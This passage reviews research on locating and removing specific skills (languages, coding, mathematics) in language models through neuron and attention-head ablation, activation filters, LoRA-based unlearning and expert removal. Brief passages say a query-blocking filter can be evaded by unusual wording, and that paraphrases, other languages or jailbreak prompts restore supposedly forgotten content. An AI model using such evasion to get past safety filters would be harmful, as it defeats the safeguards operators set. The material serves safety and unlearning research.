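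The ablation may mainly impair writing, which would explain the difference between the two tests. XNLI only requires a choice between three labels, whereas XQuAD requires an answer in Vietnamese or Hindi. A model that could no longer understand Hindi would have done much worse on XNLI, where guessing scores about 33%. But these comparisons lack a random control, and exact answers may be easier to disrupt than labels.

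*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features. Suppressing one language's features in Llama 3.2 1B similarly changed the model's perplexity without reliably affecting its accuracy on XWinograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Suppressing these features in every layer could disrupt several languages at once.

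#### Whether zero means off

Losses may also be small because setting a neuron's activation to zero doesn't fully switch it off. Many newer models use activation functions that can go below zero, and Mondal and colleagues argue that negative activations may carry information. When they replaced the activations with low values typical of each neuron instead of zero, some XQuAD scores fell much further. Llama's Vietnamese score dropped to 10, but its Hindi score stayed at 37, well above the Hindi score with the neurons set to zero.

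*Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes attempts to make models fall back on another language by switching off the neurons for the one in use. Setting their activations to zero was not enough, and the experiments needed values of −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. The activation function in these models never goes below about −0.28, so these values probably push the model away from the language as well as silencing the neurons. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the neurons were missing.

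### Why a language may be an easy case

Languages have some advantages over coding and reasoning as targets for removal. Much of a language's vocabulary is its own, especially if it has its own script. Korean, which Lee and colleagues removed by training, is an example. Most web pages and books are also in one language, so a model can learn Korean spelling and grammar from text that teaches it little about French.

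Code is less separate from a model's other skills than one human language is from another. Programs contain English words, arithmetic and logic, and programmers discuss them in ordinary prose. Reasoning has no vocabulary of its own. This may be why zeroing Llama-3.1-8B's coding weights also removed most of its mathematical ability, while switching off BLOOM's Indonesian neurons left its other languages nearly intact.

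Translation also gives researchers an unusually good way to find the relevant neurons. A Bible verse has nearly the same meaning in Arabic and Hindi, so any difference in activation is probably due to the language. Researchers have no comparable way to change whether a text is code while keeping its content the same.

The advantage is smaller for related languages, such as French and Spanish, and it disappears for English. In the Mistral model for mathematics, only 46 neurons were unique to English, and switching off the English language neurons barely affected the English score. Zhang and colleagues think that English shares its neurons with almost every other language because the model uses it as an intermediate step. A skill that a model uses for many other tasks may be hard to isolate for the same reason.

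## Intervening while the model runs, without changing its weights

The language experiments switched neurons off for every input, which also damaged whatever else those neurons did. Li and colleagues leave the weights alone and intervene only when the model seems to be using the unwanted skill. A neuron often responds to several concepts, so they consider it risky to remove one concept by setting the neuron to zero. But the same neuron may take different values when a model writes code than when it solves a mathematics problem, and those values can be used to tell which skill the model is using.

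Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection require no training. Neuron Adjust changes the values of individual neurons while the model runs. Key Space Detection lets the model run normally but withholds the answer if the overall pattern of neuron values resembles those seen when it uses the unwanted skill. Setting them up for Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on one older graphics processor.

### Neuron Adjust

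The method first runs the model on the forget set and the retain set. For every token, it records each neuron's pre-activation, the number the neuron calculates from its incoming weights before applying the non-linear function *g*. It then fits a normal distribution to each neuron's pre-activations on each set and selects the neurons whose two distributions differ most. The share of neurons it selects, called the adjusting ratio, determines how strong the intervention is.

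When the model later answers a query, the method checks the pre-activation *v* of each selected neuron. The value looks more like the forget skill if

$$\mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_f, \sigma_f) > \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r)$$

where each side is the height of a normal curve at *v*, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the forget set on the left and of the retain set on the right. In that case, the method shifts the value towards the retain distribution. The shift is probabilistic, so it includes an element of chance.

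Suppose a model should forget coding but keep mathematics. A hypothetical neuron has an average pre-activation of 2 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average of 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1. A token produces a value of 1.5. At that value, the normal curve for code has a height of 0.48 and the curve for mathematics has a height of 0.13, so the value fits code better.

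The value is one standard deviation below the coding average. If the shift keeps this relative position, the new value is −1, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. In a model where *g* turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron's activation drops from 1.5 to 0, and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream for that token. A value of −0.3 would have looked like mathematics, so the method would not have changed it.

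The curves overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. In this example, any value between about 1.2 and 4.2 looks like coding. This range contains 95% of the values on code but also 12% of those on mathematics. Li and colleagues note that Neuron Adjust can alter parts of an unrelated query because it checks each neuron separately. They also concede that it may not reduce the unwanted ability.

### Key Space Detection

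Key Space Detection considers a layer's neurons together. Li and colleagues call the list of their values, one per neuron, a key vector. They run the model on the forget set and calculate each neuron's mean and standard deviation. These define a box, and a key vector *v* is inside it if

$$|v_i - \mu_i| \le \alpha \sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i.$$

If a query produces a key vector inside the box, the system returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the model answers exactly as it would without the detector.

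#### How wide the box has to be

The multiple α sets the width of the box. It has to be fairly large because a vector falls outside the box if even one neuron is out of range. A key vector in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 values. If these were independent and normally distributed, a box of three standard deviations would contain almost none of the skill's own vectors, even with 99.7% of individual values in range. A box of four would contain about 40% of the vectors, and a box of five about 99%. Real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

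A box this wide can still exclude other skills. Suppose 100 of the neurons each have an average on mathematics that is four of the box's standard deviations away from their average on code. If α is 5 and the values vary as much on mathematics as on code, each of these neurons has only a 16% chance of putting a mathematics query outside the coding box. But the chance that none of them does is about one in 30 million, again assuming independence. Many neurons together can therefore separate two skills almost perfectly, even if no single neuron does.

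The experiment that blocked two skills at once gives an idea of how well real boxes work. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B one box for mathematics and another for Python coding, with these results:

| Benchmark | Original score | With both boxes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% | 83% |
| MBPP (coding) | 61.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MBPP+ (coding, with more test cases) | 51.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
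| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% | 0.2% |

The model can give a correct answer only if the query misses both boxes. So roughly one in six of the mathematics problems it could solve must have escaped detection, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the coding problems. A larger multiple would widen the boxes and catch more mathematics problems, but it might also catch unrelated questions. Li and colleagues have no efficient automatic way to choose the multiple or the adjusting ratio for Neuron Adjust.

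The box may also be the wrong shape. Li and colleagues warn that a skill's vectors may form a cluster with a hollow in it, like a crescent. A box around that cluster would include the hollow, so the system would refuse any unrelated queries that fell there. Researchers could miss these refusals if no benchmark covered those queries.

### Results on mathematics and coding

In work presented at a conference in April 2025, Li and colleagues tested four models that are now dated: Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They blocked mathematics while trying to keep coding, and vice versa. For most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered performance by more than 80% on the target skill and by less than 10% on other skills and MMLU. Neuron Adjust was less effective. A higher adjusting ratio led to more forgetting and had little effect on MMLU, but coding scores also fell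 slightly when mathematics was the target.

The MMLU score in the table suggests that the detector recognized the kind of word problem found in GSM8K rather than mathematics in general. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are mathematics. If the model normally got 40% of those questions right and the detector had refused all of them, the overall score would have dropped by two or three points, assuming a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The score dropped by 0.1 points, so the detector must have let nearly all of these questions through.

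This may suit someone who wants to preserve general knowledge, but it makes it hard to say the model has lost its mathematical skill. It also illustrates that the methods work only on abilities a dataset captures.

### Seven languages

Li and colleagues also tried to block seven languages one at a time in Llama-3-8B. They used MLQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, and took its passages in the target language as the forget set. A heatmap of the results has a row for each blocked language and a column for each language tested. Ideally, only the diagonal would show large losses.

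Neuron Adjust came close to this for English, Spanish and Hindi, but blocking German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused significant losses in at least one other language. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the same neuron values for these languages. Other researchers found a similar overlap when they switched off language-specific neurons, although these four languages are not close relatives.

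The method may contribute to the problem if it fits one normal curve to all the languages it should keep, because the average of that curve may not match any of them. A value typical of Vietnamese might be far from that average and closer to the curve for German, so blocking German would disturb Vietnamese too.

Key Space Detection preserved the other languages better. For most target languages, it lowered performance by more than 60% in that language and by less than 12% in the others. These results are weaker than the 80% and 10% that Li and colleagues emphasize in their summary.

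MMLU scores fell by less than 5% whichever language was the target, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that general knowledge survived. MMLU's questions are in English, so a model that had lost its English could not have kept its score. Neuron Adjust, which they say performed well at forgetting English, must therefore have disrupted MLQA-style reading comprehension in English while leaving the model able to read English exam questions. Likewise, a box drawn around English passages from MLQA cannot have contained many of the exam questions.

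### Pruning as a baseline

For comparison, Li and colleagues used selective pruning, which deletes the neurons that are most active on the forget set relative to the retain set. It worked well for removing mathematics while keeping coding. When they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense even after they deleted only 0.01% of the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, that would be about 46 of 459,000 feed-forward neurons.

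Li and colleagues think this is probably because coding and mathematics share neurons. *Reveal and Release* later cited their work as showing this overlap. The overlap is probably real, since zeroing Llama-3.1-8B's coding weights also removed most of its mathematics, but it doesn't explain the nonsense very well. If the two skills share neurons, removing mathematics should have hurt coding too. A model that loses neurons used only for these two skills should also still be able to write ordinary sentences.

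Another possibility is that pruning hit a few neurons that the model needs for any text. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected this when a small amount of extra pruning destroyed Llama 2 7B. When the retain set contains only mathematics problems, the pruning score cannot protect neurons that matter for other text. The failure is a good reason to distrust selective pruning on newer models, but it provides little evidence about how coding and mathematics relate to each other. Li and colleagues write that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it would need a finer analysis.

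### Whether abstention counts as removal

Li and colleagues describe the experiment with two boxes as "effectively erasing the learned skills". But the method doesn't change the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the detector gets its full coding ability back without retraining. Key Space Detection therefore can't protect a model whose weights are public. It could still be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers and controls what users receive.

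Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for methods that remove the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data, leaving a model practically indistinguishable from one trained without that part. They classify methods that leave the weights unchanged as external filters.

Refusing a task also differs from lacking the skill, since a model that had never seen a program would probably attempt a coding task and fail. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that reward low scores on the forget set, where a model that refuses everything can score lower than one that never learned the material.

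Their definition would also exclude much of the other research on removing skills, because there is rarely an exact list of the training documents that taught a model to code. *SoK* defines unlearning more broadly, comparing only the outputs of the two models, so it allows methods that don't change the weights. But it separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it, and Key Space Detection would clearly be suppression. The disagreement is mostly about what to call "unlearning". *SoK* adds that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may require removal.

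#### What selective refusals show

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that simple prompts and filters can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning on tests of unlearning, and they called for tests that better distinguish the two. *ICCU* (2026) describes two such filters. One asks a separate language model whether a query concerns a subject on a forbidden list, and the other is a simple trained classifier. Both accept or refuse each query without changing the model that answers it. Key Space Detection also filters queries this way, but it uses a box instead of a trained classifier.

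Its selectivity shows that coding and mathematics queries produce different activations, but not that the model stores the two skills in different places. A box could separate the queries even if both skills used exactly the same neurons at different strengths.

Neuron Adjust provides somewhat better evidence about how the model works because it changes the calculation that leads to the answer. If the model gets worse at coding but not at mathematics, coding must depend more than mathematics does on the values that the method changed. A matched control would make this more convincing, such as shifting the same number of values by the same amounts in randomly chosen neurons.

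Another weakness of Key Space Detection as a safeguard is that a user can evade it by pushing only one neuron outside its range, which an unusual wording might do. Yoon and colleagues report that paraphrases, other languages and prompts designed to get around safety training often bring back content that a model had supposedly forgotten.

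## Which abilities separate when many are tested in one model

The experiments on coding, arithmetic and languages mostly used different models, methods and tests, so if removing one skill does less damage to other abilities than removing another, the method may be the reason. In 2026, several groups applied one method to many abilities in the same model, which makes the skills easier to compare.

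### Finding the important heads with 100 tests

In March 2026, Bair, Xu and colleagues searched six Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, for the attention heads behind mathematics, Python programming, swearing and rhyming (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*).

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so disabling them one at a time takes 1,024 tests. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 400 with compressed sensing, a technique that uses a few measurements to reconstruct a signal made up mostly of zeros. To find the heads involved in mathematics, they ran the model 100 times on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, each time with a different 2% of the heads set to zero. Each head was off in about two runs. If the score drops sharply in two runs and only one head was off in both, that head is probably responsible.

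The method assumes that the effects of the heads add up:

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score in run *i*, β<sub>0</sub> is the score with every head on, Φ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if head *j* was off in that run and 0 otherwise, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the unknown effect of switching off head *j*. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 runs, infinitely many solutions fit the data. Bair and colleagues therefore used Lasso regression, which penalizes the total size of the effects and so sets most of them to exactly zero. They then switched off the five heads whose removal was estimated to hurt the score most and tested the model on the full benchmarks.

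The table shows average scores before and after. "Elsewhere" is the change, in points, in the average of MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests of general ability.

| Skill | Llama-3.1-8B | Elsewhere | Qwen2.5-7B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.5 → 37.8 | −1.0 | 82.6 → 22.1 | −1.0 |
| Python (MBPP) | 58.4 → 46.7 | −0.7 | 37.6 → 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | 100 → 20.0 | −0.5 | 100 → 38.8 | −0.3 |
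| Rhyming | 65.5 → 47.2 | −2.7 | 38.9 → 11.2 | −3.6 |

Knocking out five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by about 6 points on GSM8K and 1 on MBPP, so most of the loss in mathematics depended on which heads were knocked out. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of that loss. Nikankin and colleagues had found the same two heads copying the two numbers of a calculation to the position of the answer. Knocking out heads that Bair and colleagues found using bare sums lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points, almost as much as knocking out heads found using GSM8K itself. The model had probably lost its ability to bring numbers together for a calculation rather than its ability to reason about a word problem.

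Coding depends on a few heads in Qwen but not in Llama. Removing five heads cut MBPP scores to between 0 and 5% in all three Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, even after a slow search with 5,120 tests, removing the five heads it found only lowered the score from 58 to 38. A skill that depends on a few heads also needs others. When Bair and colleagues kept the important heads and removed most of the rest, the models performed poorly.

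The swearing result is the least convincing. The test counts the swear words in answers to 12 prompts that ask for them, and disabling a single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the count by 82%. That drop could reflect a stronger tendency to avoid swear words rather than a lost ability to produce them.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that skills are more localized in larger models. The absolute losses in Llama partly fit this conclusion, but the relative losses on GSM8K are evidence against it, because they fall from 69% in the model with one billion weights to 62% with three billion and 52% with eight billion. There is no consistent trend in Qwen.

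### Heads that several skills need

The lists of mathematics and coding heads in Llama-3.1-8B have no head in common, but Bair and colleagues had already removed what they call universal heads, which affect several tasks at once. The lack of overlap therefore may not mean that the two skills are separate.

Some of these heads are universal. Disabling one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B reduced both coding scores to zero, almost eliminated mathematical ability, and lowered general performance by 38 points. The damaged model repeated the same sentence on GSM8K and answered every MBPP problem with a function that checks for prime numbers.

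In Qwen2.5-14B, however, the head labelled "universal" mainly affected coding, which fell by 44.5 points, and mathematics, which fell by 19.7. General performance fell by only 1.9 points, and swearing and rhyming were unaffected. Qwen2.5-7B has a similar head. These heads are the most interesting in the study for judging whether coding and mathematics share machinery, but the filter excluded them. The detailed results also omit how the remaining mathematics heads affect coding and how the remaining coding heads affect mathematics.

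An attention head may also be needed for a test's format rather than its subject. In Llama-3.2-3B, knocking out a single head in the first layer lowered the MMLU score from 60 to 24, about the level of guessing. It had the same effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores for mathematics, coding and general language hardly changed. The model had probably lost the ability to handle a certain kind of multiple-choice question, but a researcher who used only WMDP and tests of general language could conclude that it had lost its hazardous knowledge.

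### Heads whose removal helps

Some attention heads make a model worse at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026), Nguyen, Bair and Kolter searched for such heads in three models with about three billion weights each. For each task, they removed each head on its own, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new examples.

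Scores rose for all 12 pairs of model and task. SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. Several other gains were only one or two points and may be noise. For example, SmolLM3 solved only eight more of the 500 MBPP problems.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a toy model with three attention heads and two tasks. Both tasks supply a feature *U*, but the first requires the model to ignore it and the second requires the model to multiply it by *a*. The model can't tell which task it is doing, so the best compromise is to multiply *U* by *a*/2. Its squared error is then

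$$\left(\frac{a}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{4}$$

on each task. They prove that, from small random starting weights, training concentrates each feature in one head. With probability 4/9, the head that carries *U* carries neither of the other two features, which the tasks need. Removing it then eliminates the error on the first task but raises the error on the second to *a*².

The toy model shows that a fully trained network can contain a head that helps one task and harms another. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this happened in the language models, where they report gains only on the task for which they chose the heads. Still, the result complicates measurements of selectivity. If an ablation damages a retained skill but also removes some interference with it, the score for that skill may hardly change, and the collateral loss will look smaller than it is.

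### Removing 24 abilities with small weight changes

Knockouts can only remove whole components. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead trained a small change to the weights for each ability they wanted to remove. They used LoRA, which turns each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> into

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* was 2, so *B* had two columns and *A* had two rows. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the addition had 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

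The training data consists of prompts with a right and a wrong answer, such as "Translate 'cat' to French", with *chat* and *chien*. Training reduces the difference

$$\log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

so that the model loses its preference for the right answer. Further terms penalize large weight changes and any effect of the additions on ordinary text.

Fu and colleagues tried to remove each of 24 abilities separately from Llama-3.2-1B. Coding was not one of them. The table shows some of the results. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.1 on Wikipedia text and an average score of 49.7% on a separate test of all 24 abilities.

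| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.1 | 51.3% |
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.3 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0% | 13.6 | 41.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
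| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 51.9% |

Translation and language generation differ most clearly in how well they separate from other abilities. Accuracy on translation fell by 25 points with no measurable damage to performance on ordinary text. Accuracy on language generation fell by about the same amount, but perplexity rose more than fourfold. Fu and colleagues attribute this to language generation relying on broad mechanisms that other abilities also use. Removing language generation also conflicts by definition with keeping perplexity low, because a model generates text by predicting it.

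The test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, so a model with no knowledge would score about 50%. Translation therefore fell almost to chance, while language generation stayed well above it. Most abilities had only 20 to 40 test examples, too few to distinguish a score of 57.5% from guessing.

The score of 0% on mathematics is more puzzling, because a model that chooses the wrong answer every time must still be able to distinguish it from the right one, or have picked up some regularity in how the wrong answers were written. The training objective probably caused this, because the difference in its formula keeps falling after it passes zero. The model would then have learned to reverse its answers without forgetting how to calculate. The same may be true of dialogue and reading comprehension, where the scores are also well below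 chance.

The translation examples in the paper ask for single words, so they are closer to a collection of facts than to the skill of translating a paragraph. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first drafts of the examples. Some of the tests seem to be poor measures of ability, since the intact model scored only 12% on "multimodal understanding" and 19% on "metacognition". Fu and colleagues did not test how quickly the abilities return with further training. Their results suggest that some abilities are harder to isolate than others, but the ranking of the 24 abilities is not reliable.

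### Languages and code compared with school subjects

In *Decodable but Not Detachable* (August 2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee compared one kind of category (English, Spanish, Chinese and code) with another (quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, none of which is a mixture-of-experts model.

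For each feed-forward neuron, they measured the average size of its activation in each of the four categories and divided it by the sum of all four. For example, if a neuron's average activation is 0.8 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of English, Spanish and code, its share for Chinese is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1} = 73\%.$$

A neuron with no preference has a 25% share in each category. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because a model may need these for any text. For each category, they then zeroed the activations of the 2% of neurons with the highest shares and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

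#### Large and specific losses for languages and code

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons had a share above 60% for one of the languages or for code. Masking a category's neurons raised the loss on that category more than random masking did, by an average of 1.82 in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. These increases multiply perplexity by about 6, 9 and 29. The average effect on the other three categories was close to zero.

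Chinese in Mistral is the most extreme case. Masking its neurons multiplied perplexity on Chinese by more than 5,000 but raised perplexity on English by only about 1%. Masking only 2,293 neurons, 0.5% of the total, multiplied perplexity on Chinese by more than 400. The Chinese and Spanish neurons are concentrated in the last layers, so masking them may mainly prevent the models from writing in these languages. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the models still understood the languages.

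They measured damage to coding ability in the same way, by how badly the models predicted the text of MBPP, not by whether the models could write working programs.

#### Weak and diffuse losses for school subjects

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any group of subjects, but a simple classifier identified the subject of a question from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. Many neurons together can reveal a category even if none is specific to it, as with Key Space Detection.

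Masking subject neurons reduced accuracy more than random masking did in Armstrong and colleagues' figures, although they describe the two effects as no different. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the average loss of accuracy beyond random masking was 0.121 to 0.181 in the target subjects and 0.031 to 0.076 in the others. The damage was poorly targeted, however. The loss in the target subjects was at most 2.4 times the loss in the others, compared with at least 37 times for languages and code.

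The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on predicting text and the other on answering multiple-choice questions. But the difference between them is so large that the choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of it.

#### Why training data might make the difference

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a model develops separate neurons for a category only if the training text for that category uses mostly different tokens from other text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts one set of neurons and leaves the neurons for English largely unchanged. Questions about cellular respiration and differential equations share most of their words and grammar, so training on either adjusts largely the same neurons.

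This explanation fits the results and the earlier experiments in which related languages were harder to separate. But the study compared existing models and did not vary their training data. A direct test would be to train a small model on text in which biology documents use a set of tokens that no other documents use, with the content unchanged. If the model then developed neurons specific to biology, the explanation would be much more convincing.

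If this is right, dangerous skills may be hard to remove. Cyberattackers and defenders use the same programming languages and much of the same vocabulary, so a model might have no separate neurons for the harmful skill.

### Why coding and mathematics fall together

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the masked models on 150 problems from GSM8K:

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
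|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Masking the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than masking random ones. This difference is at least three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. In all three models, the loss was also larger than the loss from masking the English neurons, even though the problems are in English.

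The other differences are less certain because they depend on a single random mask, which raised Qwen's score by 5 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama lost 10 points without its Chinese neurons because its Chinese training text contained more mathematics, but they don't have the data to check this.

They conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. But many of these neurons may not be specific to code, which was the only one of the four categories with many digits, brackets and equals signs. Suppose a neuron responds to equations, with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on each of the three languages. Code accounts for 67% of the total, so the neuron counts as a code neuron. If mathematical text were a fifth category and activated the neuron as strongly as code does, code's share would drop to 40%. Repeating the experiment with this fifth category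 would show whether masking the remaining code neurons still damages mathematics.

When Kum and colleagues zeroed individual weights in Llama-3.2-3B, the model could no longer code but lost only a fifth of its score on GSM8K, a test of math word problems. The experiment that masked whole neurons cut the GSM8K score by four fifths, so this method may be too coarse to separate coding from math.

Training experiments suggest that a model can learn mathematics without much practice at programming. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch, some with standalone programs in the training data and some with other text in their place. The models trained without the programs were much worse at programming but better at mathematics, especially on hard problems. Including the programs was associated with a 14% drop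 in performance on mathematical benchmarks.

Others had found benefits from training on code, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to text that combines code or mathematics with step-by-step explanations. They kept such text in the training data, so their models still saw plenty of code. The experiment shows that learning mathematics doesn't depend on training on standalone programs, but a model that learns both mathematics and coding could still use the same neurons for both.

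### Shared mechanism or shared format

Coding and mathematics could share a mechanism, such as tracking quantities over several steps, or they could share only a format, since both use symbols and require exact answers. To tell which, an experiment has to vary the format while keeping the problem the same.

Naganna and colleagues compared single calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code, and found that all three rely on many of the same neurons in late layers. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's activations, and the answer became readable at about the same layer in all three formats. But earlier work they cite found that the attention heads that carry the numbers in plain sums are not enough for word problems and code. The models may therefore process each format differently and then use many of the same neurons to calculate.

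This is good evidence of a shared mechanism for calculation, but it can't explain all of the overlap, because a programmer can write *a + b* without working out the sum. Three further tests on models with masked code neurons would help:

- Rewrite GSM8K problems with every number in words, and ask for the solution in words. If the masked model's losses mostly disappear, the neurons were probably handling symbols.
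- Measure how well the model predicts text that is full of symbols but requires little reasoning, such as tables of addresses. A large loss would also point to format.
- Retrain the model on programs that involve no arithmetic, then test it on mathematics in prose. If mathematics returns without any mathematical examples, the two skills probably share more than symbols. An intact model should get the same training as a control, in case it improves too.

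## Whether the separation survives stricter tests

An ablation can seem to remove one skill and spare the rest even if the model doesn't keep that skill separate. The benchmark may measure something other than the skill, or the result may hold only for the texts used in the test. The target skill may also be the most fragile, and so fail first when the ablation damages the whole model.

### How ordinary damage can look selective

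*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that removing a random quarter of Qwen3's neurons wiped out its coding but did much less damage to some other abilities. Random removal lowered scores on coding and mathematics tests by 70 to 95 points more than removing the least important quarter did, but the difference was only 7 to 13 points on tests of common sense, medicine and Chinese general knowledge. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the missing neurons were specific to coding and mathematics, even though they were chosen at random.

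A random control of equal size would expose this mistake, but it helps less when the targeted ablation also does more general damage than the control, as zeroing the coding weights in Llama-3.1-8B did. Researchers can enlarge the random ablation until it harms performance on ordinary text equally, and then compare the coding scores. They can also look for a second set of neurons with the opposite effect. If removing one set destroys coding but spares mathematics, and removing the other does the reverse, fragility can't explain both results.

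Benchmark scores can also be misleading. Qwen1.5, an older Alibaba model, scored 14.6% on a medical test with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Removing its "medical neurons" raised the score to 35.4% or 46.4%, depending on how the researchers had identified them. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. After the ablation that raised its score to 35.4%, it answered "no" to 481. The ablations had changed the model's most common answer, and none of these scores is a good measure of its medical knowledge.

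### Six families of experts in Command A+

In June 2026, Salomone and colleagues ran a stricter test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion weights. They pre-registered their hypotheses before running any ablations.

The researchers first recorded how much the router used each expert on different kinds of text. For each of six abilities (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they chose the 16 experts that the router favoured most on the relevant text. They hypothesised that disabling each family of experts would damage its own ability and largely spare the others. To disable a family, they prevented the router from choosing its experts in any layer, so it used other experts instead.

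A family had to meet two conditions:

- The damage to its own ability had to exceed the damage from disabling 16 random experts. The threshold was the average of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to another ability had to be at most a third of the damage to its own.

Salomone and colleagues applied these conditions to the measured values and then, more strictly, to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. Their four metrics were the share of tasks solved and the loss on three kinds of text: problems, correct solutions and ordinary text in each language. For languages, they tested on Wikipedia articles that they had not used to choose the experts.

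| Family | Rise in loss on its own ability | Threshold from random experts | Worst side effect | Basic rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
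| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | fail | fail |

#### Why five families failed

Only the Arabic family of experts met the strict rule. Removing the general-reasoning family did no more damage than removing random experts might. Removing the Chinese family harmed English more than half as much as it harmed Chinese.

The result for Spanish depended on the corpus. Disabling the Spanish family looked selective on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia the damage to Arabic was almost exactly a third of the damage to Spanish. The family passed the basic rule by only 0.002.

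For mathematics, the result depended on the metric. The family looked selective when measured by loss on correct solutions, though not under the strict rule. But when the model had to solve problems, its score fell by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These drops amount to only four of 25 questions and about nine of 80.

Code missed the basic rule by 0.009. Disabling the code family of experts didn't change the score on 60 HumanEval problems, but it raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 and on mathematics problems by 0.62. The experts clearly help the model process code, but 60 problems are too few to show whether the model can write programs as well without them.

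#### How much the result shows

Most of the test used a compressed version of Command A+ with 4-bit weights. The full-precision model gave the same result under the strict rule, where only Arabic succeeded, but Spanish now narrowly failed the basic rule too.

The rule may be too strict, however, because it counts all damage to other abilities as a side effect, including damage that removing any 16 experts would cause. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is below the random threshold of 0.64 for Arabic, so this damage may have little to do with Spanish. The same is true of the mathematics family's effect on general reasoning. Subtracting the average random damage from both sides of the comparison would give a fairer test of whether the abilities are separate, although users would experience the side effects either way.

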